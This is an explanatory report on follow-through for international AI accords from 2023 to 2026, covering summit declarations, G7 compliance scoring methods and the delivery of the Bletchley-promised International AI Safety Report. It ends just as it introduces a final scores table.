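# Follow-through on international AI declarations and accords, 2023–2026

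## The accords of 2023–2026 and what governments promised

International AI accords are texts in which governments agree on how they, or the companies they oversee, should develop and use artificial intelligence. The current series began in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By November 2026 it included summit declarations, a code of conduct for companies, resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly, statements by the American and Chinese governments, and one treaty. Only the treaty can create new legal duties for states. The others depend on governments keeping their promises. Estimating whether governments will keep their next summit pledge requires knowing whether they kept the earlier ones.

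In this report, a promise is a single commitment that an outsider could check, with a named actor, an action and, ideally, a deadline. Follow-through is whatever anyone did about the promise after governments adopted the text. An accord usually contains several promises, but the table gives only the central one.

| Date | Accord | Who joined | Binding? | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, with the EU | No | AI developers carry out 11 safety and transparency actions |
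| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand from October 2024 | No | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | All UN members, without a vote | No | Develop safeguards and spread the benefits of AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul declaration, ministerial statement and company commitments | 10 countries and the EU (declaration); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); 16 companies | No | Identify thresholds for severe risk; companies publish safety frameworks |
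| 1 July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building | All UN members, without a vote | No | Help developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI (opened for signature) | Ten signatories on the first day, among them the EU, the UK and the US | Yes, for parties that ratify, once in force | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
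| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement, Lima | US and China | No | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union; not the US or the UK | No | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution on a scientific panel and global dialogue | All UN members, without a vote | On the UN's own bodies only | Create a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
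| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and international organisations | No | Widen access to AI, under seven headings |
| May 2026 | US–China agreement, Beijing | US and China | No | Hold talks on AI between the two governments |
| 25–26 September 2026 | US–China statements, Washington | US and China | No | Meet again on AI by or in November; set up a channel for AI incidents |
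| 19 November 2026 | US–China understanding, Shenzhen | US and China, by an American account | No | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

### What the texts contain

Four of the accords come from a series of summits that the British government started at Bletchley Park. The first summit was about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones then in existence. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants set themselves an agenda of identifying risks of shared concern, building a scientific understanding of them, and developing risk-based policies in each country, including tools for safety testing and more transparency from the companies that build the models. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.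 The only future date in the text is 2024, for the next meeting.

The two best-known products of Bletchley appear in a British government statement to the UK Parliament, not in the declaration. One was a "State of the Science" report, led by the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, which would collect what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The other was the British AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test such models and study their safety. Judging Bletchley by the declaration alone means judging much vaguer commitments than if these announcements are included.

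The Seoul summit six months later produced more specific promises, some of them from companies. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, pledged to carry out red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. They also pledged to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish frameworks for dealing with severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can tell from this last pledge who promised to do what and by when, which they can rarely tell from the Bletchley text.

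Later summits had a wider range of participants and covered other subjects. The organisers in Paris dropped "safety" from the title and called the event the AI Action Summit. In New Delhi a year later, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the declaration covered seven "chakras", or pillars, including affordable infrastructure, research, workforce skills and energy efficiency. Another pillar was secure and trusted AI, under which the participants recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry. It is hard to say what would count as a government breaching most of these provisions.

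The G7 issued its code two days before the Bletchley summit, having begun work on generative AI at its Hiroshima meeting in May 2023. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists the 11 actions that the leaders asked developers to take. These include identifying risks, watching for weaknesses after release, reporting publicly, setting up security controls, labelling content to show where it came from, and safeguarding the data that go into a model.

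The U.S.-China items are the shortest and the hardest to classify. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Eighteen months later, after President Donald Trump visited Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington that September, the two sides announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a further meeting, but in separate statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the White House version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version, so a meeting in October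 would have met only the American deadline. The American statement also uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI", but this is just the Trump administration's preferred name for the same technology and does not limit the promise to a more powerful future kind.

The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is even thinner. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the two presidents met. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him speaking first of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human being involved. The first promise is far broader than the second. Strictly, an accord needs an agreed text, and an interview is not one. The table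 includes the understanding because it is the only one of the three US–China items from 2026 that would limit what a military may do, but any count should mark it as doubtful.

### Declarations, codes, resolutions and treaties

Declarations and leaders' statements record what governments intend. They tend to use verbs such as "resolve", "affirm" and "recognise", which express a political position without creating a legal duty. A government that later changes its mind faces political consequences at most.

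The G7 leaders wrote the Hiroshima code for AI developers, none of which had to accept it. A developer that ignores the code has therefore broken no promise of its own, but a company that signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework has broken its promise.

The UN General Assembly can only recommend conduct to its 193 member states, but it has authority over the UN's own institutions. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution calling on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. That call added no new legal duty. In August 2025 the Assembly decided to create a scientific panel, and UN officials had to carry out that decision, so describing it as non-binding would be misleading.

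A treaty is a written agreement under international law that its parties must carry out in good faith. The only treaty in the table is a convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention.

States join a treaty in stages. A government first signs, signalling that it intends to join. In the meantime it must not act so as to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry the treaty out. Ratification is the later, formal consent to be bound, and it usually follows a decision at home. In the United States, for example, the president needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. Entry into force is the date on which the treaty starts to bind the parties that have ratified it. The AI convention must first be ratified by five signatories, including at least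 three members of the Council of Europe. Three months must then pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the last ratification needed came on 10 March, the convention would enter into force on 1 July, but it would not bind a country that had only signed.

Forecasting questions often blur these stages. For example, "Will the United States join the AI convention?" could be asking about signing, which the United States did in September 2024, or about ratification, which depends on the Senate.

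### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a builder promises to finish a new kitchen by Christmas. A homeowner could judge the promise by studying the plans and the builder's manner, or by checking how often such promises come true. If 160 of the last 400 kitchens in the city were ready on time, the base rate is 40 percent. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, and that set, here the 400 kitchens, is called the reference class.

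Now suppose this builder has fitted three kitchens before and finished all three on time. Those jobs form a second reference class, with a rate of 100 percent. It is much closer to the case at hand, but it contains only three kitchens. Most people would take the builder's record into account without treating it as proof that the next job will finish on time. The sensible estimate lies somewhere between 40 and 100 percent, but it is hard to say where.

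Forecasters of AI accords have to draw much of their evidence from other fields. Governments have made agreements about arms, trade, pollution and human rights for generations, and scholars have checked many of them against what happened afterwards. There is a decent case for applying that record to AI, since the same foreign ministries negotiate AI accords, with the same habits and under the same domestic pressures. The case against is that AI changes within months, private companies build most of it, and inspectors cannot count it from satellite photographs.

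The AI record is directly relevant but short, with only thirteen entries in about three years. The entries are also not independent. The Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts descend from Bletchley, and the three US–China entries of 2026 involve the same two leaders within about six months. Some of the promises are too recent to be fairly called broken. The forecaster has to decide whether to use this record to adjust the historical rates slightly, replace them with it, or set it aside until it is longer.

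### Which texts the table leaves out

Any follow-through rate that a forecaster takes from the AI record depends on which texts it includes. The thirteen entries had to come from governments, have AI as their main subject, and date from October 2023 or later. The date condition excludes the OECD's 2019 AI principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI. The EU's AI Act is also excluded, because it is legislation that courts can enforce. The Seoul company commitments are a partial exception to the first condition, included because the host governments brokered them as part of the summit.

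Beyond that, the choice depends on prominence and on avoiding double counting, and another author could reasonably choose differently. The G7 returned to the Hiroshima code in at least five further texts listed by CAIDP, from Trento, Apulia and Cernobbio in 2024 and from Kananaskis and Montréal in 2025. The UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024 already promised a scientific panel, so including it alongside the resolution of August 2025 would score one promise twice. The sample also omits several declarations on military AI, including one that the United States launched in 2023, and the working agreements between national AI safety institutes. Two omissions from 2026 are more debatable. The first is the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which the United States and China both signed and which Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* connects with a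 meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill. The second is the AI partnerships that China formed with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, as Asia Times reported. Leaving those partnerships out tilts the sample towards accords in which Western governments took part.

Including easy promises can raise the follow-through rate substantially. Suppose governments kept six of ten central promises, a rate of 60 percent. Adding five follow-up communiqués that promise only to continue supporting an existing scheme, and scoring all five as kept, would raise the rate to 73 percent without adding evidence about whether governments keep difficult promises. Including prominent texts probably also raises the rate, because officials have more reason to deliver on a text that journalists remember. The table's rates can help predict whether governments will keep the promises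 they sign, but they can't help predict whether governments will sign in the first place, because the sample excludes negotiations that collapsed before anyone agreed on a text.

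## Turning a vague declaration into promises that can be checked

Governments rarely number the promises in a declaration, so someone has to identify them in the text before anyone can count how many were kept. Two careful readers can list different promises from the same declaration, and so calculate different success rates. A written procedure lets other people see where the readers used judgement, though it doesn't remove the need for it.

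### From sentences to scores

1. Split the text into sentences, and divide a sentence again if it promises two separate actions. University of Toronto researchers, who have graded G7 summits since 1996, set out their rules in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They count a pledge to cut energy imports through conservation and through alternative energy as two promises, since they can measure each action separately. A list that follows the word "including" usually stays whole.

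2. Keep the sentences in which the parties commit themselves to act. The Toronto researchers accept verbs such as "commit", "pledge", "agree" and "will". They reject "welcome", "urge" and "note", and decide case by case on "support", "promote" and "encourage". The commitment also has to fall on the parties or on institutions they control. At Bletchley the participants encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. That was a request, mostly to companies, and no government could break it.

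3. Record the actor, the verb, the object and the deadline. For the Seoul company pledge these are sixteen developers, "publish", safety frameworks, and the Paris summit of February 2025. If the text gives no deadline, the coder has to choose one and write it down, because the choice can decide the result. Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had kept 33 percent of their campaign pledges after one year and 72 percent by the end of their mandates, according to Laval University figures cited by the Global Governance Program.

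4. Write the test before looking at any evidence. The test describes what would count as full delivery, partial delivery and failure. For the Seoul pledge, the coder would have to decide in advance whether a two-page blog post is a framework, and what score to give if twelve of the sixteen companies publish one.

5. Score the promise on the grid below, and date the score. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, put American compliance at 95 percent in December 2024 and at 75 percent the following May, by which time Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president.

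6. Label the promise as an output or a behavioural constraint. Outputs are reports, bodies, meetings and reporting schemes. A behavioural constraint makes a state or company do, or refrain from, something it would otherwise have chosen differently. Publishing a safety framework is an output, while halting work on a model because it crossed a threshold in the framework would be a constraint. Some promises, such as one to spend more on AI training, fit neither label, and it is better to leave them unlabelled than to force them.

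| Score | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Delivered | The actor did what it promised, in full and on time |
| Partly delivered | The actor did a substantial part of it, or did it late, or only some of the actors did it |
| Not delivered | The deadline has passed and the evidence shows that the actor did not do it, or did the opposite |
| Not observable | Outsiders have no way to find out |
| Not yet due | The deadline is still ahead |

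Distinguishing "not delivered" from "not observable" takes the most care. If a government promised to publish a report and nobody can find it, that is good evidence of failure. But if it promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions, outsiders would not expect to find evidence either way, so a score of "not delivered" would be a guess.

### Compliance, effectiveness and counterfactual effect

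The grid measures compliance, or whether the promised act happened. An accord is effective if the problem it addressed shrank. It has a counterfactual effect if the promised act would not have happened without it. People often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

In June 2024 the G7 leaders promised to try to make AI a force for inclusion and equal opportunity in employment. A year later the Toronto researchers found that seven of the eight members, counting the EU, had fully complied. The researchers had looked for actions such as programmes and research funding. They did not try to assess whether workers had more equal opportunities as a result.

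It is harder still to check whether a pledge changed what a government did. If the G7 leaders pledge to ratify a treaty that Canada ratified years ago, Canada earns full marks under the Toronto rules as long as it doesn't withdraw, even though the pledge changed nothing there. The researchers don't require proof that a summit caused an action, and they warn against assuming it did without tracing the decision in detail. For an AI accord, this might mean finding out whether a government had budgeted for its safety institute before the summit, or whether similar countries that stayed away also set one up.

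Measuring compliance is enough for a forecaster who only wants to know whether governments will do what they promised. Anyone deciding whether accords are worth negotiating needs to know how much they change what governments would have done anyway. A high compliance rate is weak evidence of such change, because governments can achieve perfect compliance by promising what they already planned to do.

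### How the Toronto researchers score the G7

The G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of students, academics and professionals, has the longest-running compliance record that covers AI promises. After each summit it picks a set of promises, 20 in recent years, and gives each member one of three scores on each promise. Full compliance earns +1, partial compliance or work in progress earns 0, and failure or contrary action earns −1. The group averages the eight scores and converts the average to a percentage:

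percentage = (score + 1) / 2 × 100

One of the 2025 promises was to reduce the risk of extreme wildfires. Canada, the United States and the EU each got +1, and the other five members got 0. The average is 3/8, or +0.38 after rounding, and (0.38 + 1) / 2 gives 69 percent. Only three of the eight members, or 38 percent, kept the promise, and the rest of the 69 percent comes from the half credit that each 0 receives. Five full scores, one partial score and two failures would also produce 69 percent, so the figure doesn't show whether any member broke the promise.

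The AI and digital scores since 2023 come from three final reports. Hazra and Bisagni (2024) cover the 2023 summit in *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*, Rudolph and MacKellar cover the 2024 summit, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) cover the 2025 summit in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*.

| Summit | Promise, in short | Score | All 20 promises |
|---|---|---|---|
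| 2023, Hiroshima | Increase trust in the digital ecosystem | +0.88 (94%) | +0.91 (96%) |
| 2024, Apulia | Make AI foster inclusion and equal opportunities at work | +0.88 (94%) | +0.83 (92%) |
| 2024, Apulia | Work towards closing digital divides | +0.88 (94%) | |
| 2025, Kananaskis | Sustain investment in AI adoption by smaller firms | +0.75 (88%) | +0.61 (80%) |
| 2025, Kananaskis | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | +0.75 (88%) | |
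| 2025, Kananaskis | Work with poorer countries to close digital divides | +0.88 (94%) | |
| 2025, Kananaskis | Promote investment in quantum technology | +1.00 (100%) | |
| 2025, Kananaskis | Promote security measures that resist quantum computers | +0.75 (88%) | |
| 2025, Kananaskis | Support training for quantum jobs | +0.75 (88%) | |

Compliance with the six digital promises of 2025 averages 91 percent, well above that summit's overall score. Scott, the group's legal director, puts longer-run average compliance at 74 percent for the 22 digital and AI promises assessed, slightly below the 78 percent for G7 promises on all subjects.

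None of these scores covers the Hiroshima code, the G7's best-known AI text. The leaders issued it in October 2023, five months after that year's summit, and the researchers took their 20 promises from the summit itself. The three AI promises they assessed concern jobs, small firms and energy, so a government could keep all three without restricting any AI developer.

The sample is small as well. The researchers assessed 20 of the 653 promises made in 2023, 20 of 469 in 2024 and 20 of 148 in 2025. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 332 digital, AI and quantum promises since the G7 began, of which 22, or about one in fifteen, were assessed. The researchers do not choose at random. They look first for importance, a spread of subjects and a fit with the host's priorities, and can then favour promises that members could fulfil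 within a year and for which information is available. These criteria are sensible for volunteers with a deadline, but they probably leave out many of the promises that governments find easiest to neglect.

### Why the scores run high

The scoring rules for the 2024 promise on AI and work show how little a government needs to do to comply. For full compliance, Rudolph and MacKellar required four "strong actions" during the eleven-month assessment period. Strong actions include funding research on how AI will change work, setting up a retraining programme, and working with companies to create AI jobs. It is hard to imagine a large, rich country not doing four such things in that time, even without a summit.

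Partial compliance requires less, either one strong action or four weak ones. Weak actions can include attending meetings and "verbal affirmations of support". A government that only talked could therefore get the partial-compliance score of 0, which the formula converts to 50 percent, while on the five-point grid it would be rated as having delivered nothing.

Counting any supporting action as compliance raises scores most for promises that don't name a specific output. In 2025 all eight members got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", a phrase that almost any conservation measure satisfies. The lowest score of the year, 31 percent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with a set of minimum criteria. Assessors can check whether a roadmap exists, and related speeches can't substitute for one.

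There is some evidence that easy promises do not inflate the average. John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group, sorted the 2025 promises by their verbs and found that the ambitious ones, which commit members to do more than before, scored 78 percent at the interim stage, while the unambitious ones scored 35 percent. But most of that gap comes from a penalty Kirton applied, which halved the unambitious promises' scores from an average of about 70 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from the minerals roadmap, which counts as unambitious because "develop a roadmap" is on Kirton's list of unambitious phrases. Without it, the other seven unambitious promises average about 76 percent. Kirton also found a gap for the 1996 summit, of 78 to 60 percent, but it rests on only 21 promises.

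One rule in the Toronto manual pushes scores down by requiring analysts to give −1 when they have exhausted their sources and found nothing. But the report template in the same manual requires them to leave out members for which data are lacking. If six members complied fully and the analysts found nothing on the other two, the score would be 75 percent under the first instruction and 100 percent under the second.

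The Toronto scores are more useful for comparisons than as probabilities. The same lenient rules apply to every member, so the gap between Japan's average of 65 percent on the 2025 promises and Canada's 93 percent probably reflects a real difference in compliance. Anyone using the long-run score of 78 percent as a starting rate for AI accords would be mistaken to read it as the chance that a government will keep a specific, demanding promise.

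### Two sentences from Bletchley, coded twice

In the Bletchley Declaration, the participants "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on the safety of frontier AI. They also write, "We look forward to meeting again in 2024." Two hypothetical coders, Ana and Ben, independently code these sentences.

Ana and Ben both keep the sentence about the network, though "resolve" appears on none of the Toronto verb lists and "support" is one of the doubtful cases. They agree that the actors are all the participants, that a network is an output, and that the text gives no deadline, and both allow until the end of 2024. But Ana will score the promise as delivered if any group of participants sets up a joint research network, while Ben reads "internationally inclusive" as requiring most of the participants, including China and several developing countries. If ten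 rich democracies formed a network, Ana would score the promise as delivered and Ben would score it as partly delivered.

A third coder might object to both tests because, according to the UK Government text, the network "encompasses and complements existing and new" collaboration. Scientists from these countries were already working together in November 2023, so on a literal reading, part of the network already existed when the governments promised to support it.

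Ana and Ben disagree earlier in the process over whether to keep the sentence about meeting again. Ana keeps it because it has an actor, an action and a date, and she scores it as delivered because South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024. Ben drops it because "look forward to" is on the Toronto list of phrases that don't commit anyone. Ana must then decide whose attendance counts. On the Toronto scale for summit attendance, a government gets +1 if its leader goes, 0 if it sends a deputy and −1 if it sends anyone lower.

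In this imagined case, Ana counts two promises and reports that both were delivered, while Ben counts one and reports that it was partly delivered. Neither misread the text. The sentence with the firmer verb was harder to check than the other.

Two coders who each work through a whole text can measure how much they agree. A simple percentage overstates their agreement, because two people ticking boxes at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that chance agreement. The invented numbers below show how two coders, Ana and Ben, judged which of 40 sentences are promises.

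| Invented data | Ben: promise | Ben: not a promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: promise | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Ana: not a promise | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Ana and Ben agree on 14 + 18 = 32 sentences, or 0.80 of the total. Ana labels 0.50 of the sentences as promises and Ben labels 0.40. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both have said "promise" for 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of the sentences and "not a promise" for 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, so chance agreement is 0.50.

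kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so Ana and Ben achieved 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. Most of their disagreements were over the six sentences that only Ana counted. They should look for the rule behind those six, probably one about a verb, agree on it, and code a new text before scoring anything.

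Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every score is the same. In Hazra and Bisagni's tables for the 2023 summit, 146 of the 160 scores are +1, 14 are 0, and none is −1. Two analysts assigning scores at random in those proportions would agree 84 percent of the time. If two real analysts agreed on 90 percent of the scores, their kappa would be only 0.37. Even a high kappa wouldn't prove the scores right, since two analysts who apply the same lenient test can agree on everything.

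### Errors that change the result

The most tempting error is to choose the test after seeing the evidence. Even an honest coder who already knows that ten governments formed a research network will find it easy to decide that ten is "inclusive". Coders can easily guard against this by saving a dated copy of the tests before the search begins. If they have to change a test later, it is best to publish the scores under both versions.

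Another mistake is to count announcements as delivery. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents. The announcement is a promise, and counting it as kept would require evidence that the channel exists, such as named contact points or a first exchange. For promises of money, the Global Governance Program tells analysts to look beyond the press release for proof that a government authorised and paid out the funds, and to justify the score if they can't find any.

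Leaving vague promises out of the count can distort an accord's follow-through rate. Suppose an accord contains ten promises, of which governments kept four and broke two, and the other four can't be observed. Excluding those four gives a rate of four in six, or 67 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 40 percent, if governments broke all four, to 80 percent, if they kept them all. A coder who publishes only the 67 percent assumes that governments keep promises nobody can check as often as those everybody can, even though they have less reason to keep the ones nobody can check. Publishing the range is less precise but avoids that assumption.

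Secondary trackers save a lot of work, but their summaries contain mistakes. *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, a book published for the 2026 meeting, gives an interim score of 88 percent for the promise on AI in energy. The table in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives 81 percent, though the same two people wrote both. Their final report gives the score for border management as 94 percent in the text and 100 percent in the table.

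More seriously, Scott's long-run figure of 74 percent for digital promises is inconsistent with the yearly scores Scott reports. Scott names 2019 as the worst year, at 72 percent. Even if 18 of the 22 promises had scored 72 percent, and the other four had the scores Scott reports for 2000, 2023 and 2024, the average would be 76 percent. Scott also gives 97 percent for 2023, but the final report gives 94 percent for the only digital promise assessed. These gaps are too small to change anyone's view of the G7, but with thirteen AI accords, one wrong entry changes the success rate by almost eight percentage points. A score is therefore worth checking against the member-by-member table, and then the evidence behind it, before it is copied.

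## The scientific report promised at Bletchley

The clearest promise made at Bletchley was for a scientific report, which the declaration does not mention. The promise appears in a short statement that the summit's British chair issued a day later, the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It records that the countries present had "agreed to support the development" of an international report on frontier AI, which would appear before the next summit.

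In May 2024 a UK Government press release presented the commitment to support the report as part of the declaration, but the declaration doesn't mention a report. The commitment is in the chair's statement, which lists Mexico as a participant although the declaration does not, so 29 countries and the EU agreed to support the report.

Britain took on most of the work, agreeing to commission Yoshua Bengio as chair and set up a secretariat. The other governments promised only their support, which in practice meant nominating one person each to an advisory panel. The statement also set the aim, with no end date, of sustaining the shared understanding as AI capabilities increased.

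### Five publications in under two years

| Publication | Date | Contributing experts | Countries with a nominee | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | 30 | Seoul, four days later |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 100 | 30 | Paris, 12 days later |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | | 30 | |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | | 30 | |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 | New Delhi, later that month |

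The report's name changed from "State of the Science" to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* and then to *International AI Safety Report*. The EU and the UN also nominated panel members for every edition, and the OECD did so from the first full report onwards.

Britain met the deadline only if the interim report counts. The chair's statement mentions one report and no interim version. Three months later, the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) split the first report into two instalments, due in the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The first instalment came out in time for the Seoul summit, the original deadline. The second came out eight months after the summit and four weeks after its revised date.

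A strict coder could call that late, and it is a little uncomfortable that the government redefined its promise after making it. But "delivered" seems the fairer score, because the interim report was substantial. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, by Bengio and 16 other writers (2024), runs to more than 80 pages and covers capabilities, risks and technical safeguards, as the chair's statement had described.

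The two updates went beyond what had been promised at Bletchley. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, which Bengio and colleagues published a month later, covered technical safeguards and risk management. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the writers added the updates because they thought AI was moving too fast for one report a year.

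The second edition is 220 pages long, including about 60 pages of references at the end. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They did so partly to avoid overlap with the UN Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, according to that panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The change also brought the series closer to the original promise, because the chair's statement had asked for a narrow review of frontier models and the earlier editions had covered much more.

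### Who controlled the text

The rules of February 2024 gave Bengio the final decision on scope, writers and wording. The panel of government nominees had to meet at least twice for each report and could comment on drafts. If its members could not agree, Bengio decided, and anyone who still disagreed could have a dissenting view printed in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has one page for "Differing views".

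Bengio had unusual freedom over a report that governments sponsored. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, line by line, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. No government had that power over Bengio's report. In return, governments did not have to endorse it, and each full edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

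The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) went further and claimed that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content. That claim is too strong, because both had influence, though not control. The same page mentions that industry leaders reviewed the report and that the writers included their comments "where needed". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 18 companies that reviewed the second edition. British officials also managed the recruitment of the first writers and advised Bengio on whom to choose.

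Britain commissioned the series and has hosted its secretariat throughout at the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute. The second edition lists nine secretariat staff from that institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The British state owns the copyright. The chair's statement of 2023 gives no budget, so the cost of keeping the promise is unclear.

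### The United States drops out

Twenty-nine countries backed the second edition, all of the previous 30 except the United States. Bengio confirmed at the launch that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

The United States probably withdrew its support in the last weeks before publication. Under President Biden, the US Department of Commerce had supplied a nominee for the interim report. The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*, a panel list updated in July 2025, almost six months into President Trump's second term, still names a lawyer from the department. The Second Key Update in November still counted 30 countries.

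The American government has not explained why, and the Department of Commerce did not answer journalists who asked. Officials may have disliked something in the text, or the report may have been caught in a wider retreat from international commitments, which included leaving the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. A year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). But American officials stayed on the panel for months after that speech, so general hostility to safety concerns doesn't explain the timing very well.

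The refusal had no practical effect on publication. It matters more for the report's purpose, because the report was meant to provide a shared understanding and most of the companies whose models it assesses are based in the United States. China's nominee stayed on the panel.

### Why this promise was easy to keep

Britain could have kept most of the promise alone. It chose the chair, staffed the secretariat and published the first full report on its own website. The other governments each had to nominate one person, and some were slow to do so. The July 2025 list shows Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination". The American refusal removed one name from a list but did not stop the second edition, as it might have if all the sponsors had been required to approve the text.

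It also helped that the promise named a person. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and his reputation would have suffered if the report was late or poor. The report was due at a summit, and everyone at Seoul would have noticed if the ministers had no report to discuss. The host of each summit also had a use for the report. A South Korean minister wrote a foreword to the interim report, and an Indian minister wrote one to the second edition.

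Probably most important, the chair's statement ruled out policy recommendations. Governments could nominate experts without worrying that the report would recommend licensing developers or halting the training of a model, so even rivals who would never have agreed on rules could agree to the report. Every edition has kept to this restriction, which is one reason to doubt that the report alone would change what governments do.

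### Citation and influence

Governments have officially endorsed the report, but none of the three endorsements described here identifies a decision that the report changed. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first full report to the chair of a parliamentary committee and placed copies in the libraries of both Houses. The Australian government republished the second edition's findings in *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page that also names Australia's panel member. In March 2026, Lloyd (2026) called the report "an important foundation for international collaboration" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords.

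A citation in a law or a regulator's guidance would be better evidence, but still not enough. Suppose a regulator requires companies to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and cites the second edition in a footnote. Its staff may have read the chapter and acted on it, or they may have settled the rule first and looked for a respectable source afterwards. An outsider would need a draft of the rule from before the report, or an official's account of the discussion, to know which happened.

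In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Companies had promised such frameworks at Seoul in May 2024, when only the interim report existed, so that pledge is a simpler explanation than the report's influence.

Several governments meanwhile moved away from the report's concerns. Lawfare describes how the G7 scaled back its language on AI safety in favour of messages about prosperity, and the New Delhi Declaration, issued less than three weeks after the report's second edition, endorsed voluntary measures led by industry. The shift might have gone further without the report, but a large effect on the summit texts seems unlikely. Bengio did not expect one, and told Transformer before the New Delhi summit that the meeting was unlikely to produce treaties. Bengio thought AI was still advancing much faster than the means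 of managing its risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

Defenders of the report can fairly reply that two years is too soon to judge. A large group writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) held that the report had achieved a great deal quickly. Drawing on experience with climate change, they argued that agreeing on the facts is an important first step towards collective action. If they are right, governments would not have to begin their next difficult negotiation by arguing about what the models can do. That is plausible, but no one can check it yet.

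### The third edition and the scores

A third edition is uncertain. In January 2025 the British government agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report, and Bengio agreed to remain chair for that year. In an answer in March 2026, Lloyd confirmed that Britain was still the secretariat but mentioned neither a further edition nor money for one. If the interval between editions stays the same, the next would be due in early 2027. Britain's open-ended commitment makes a third edition more likely than not, though a commission with a budget would be stronger evidence.

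The scores below are as of December 2026. Every promise in the table concerns an output.

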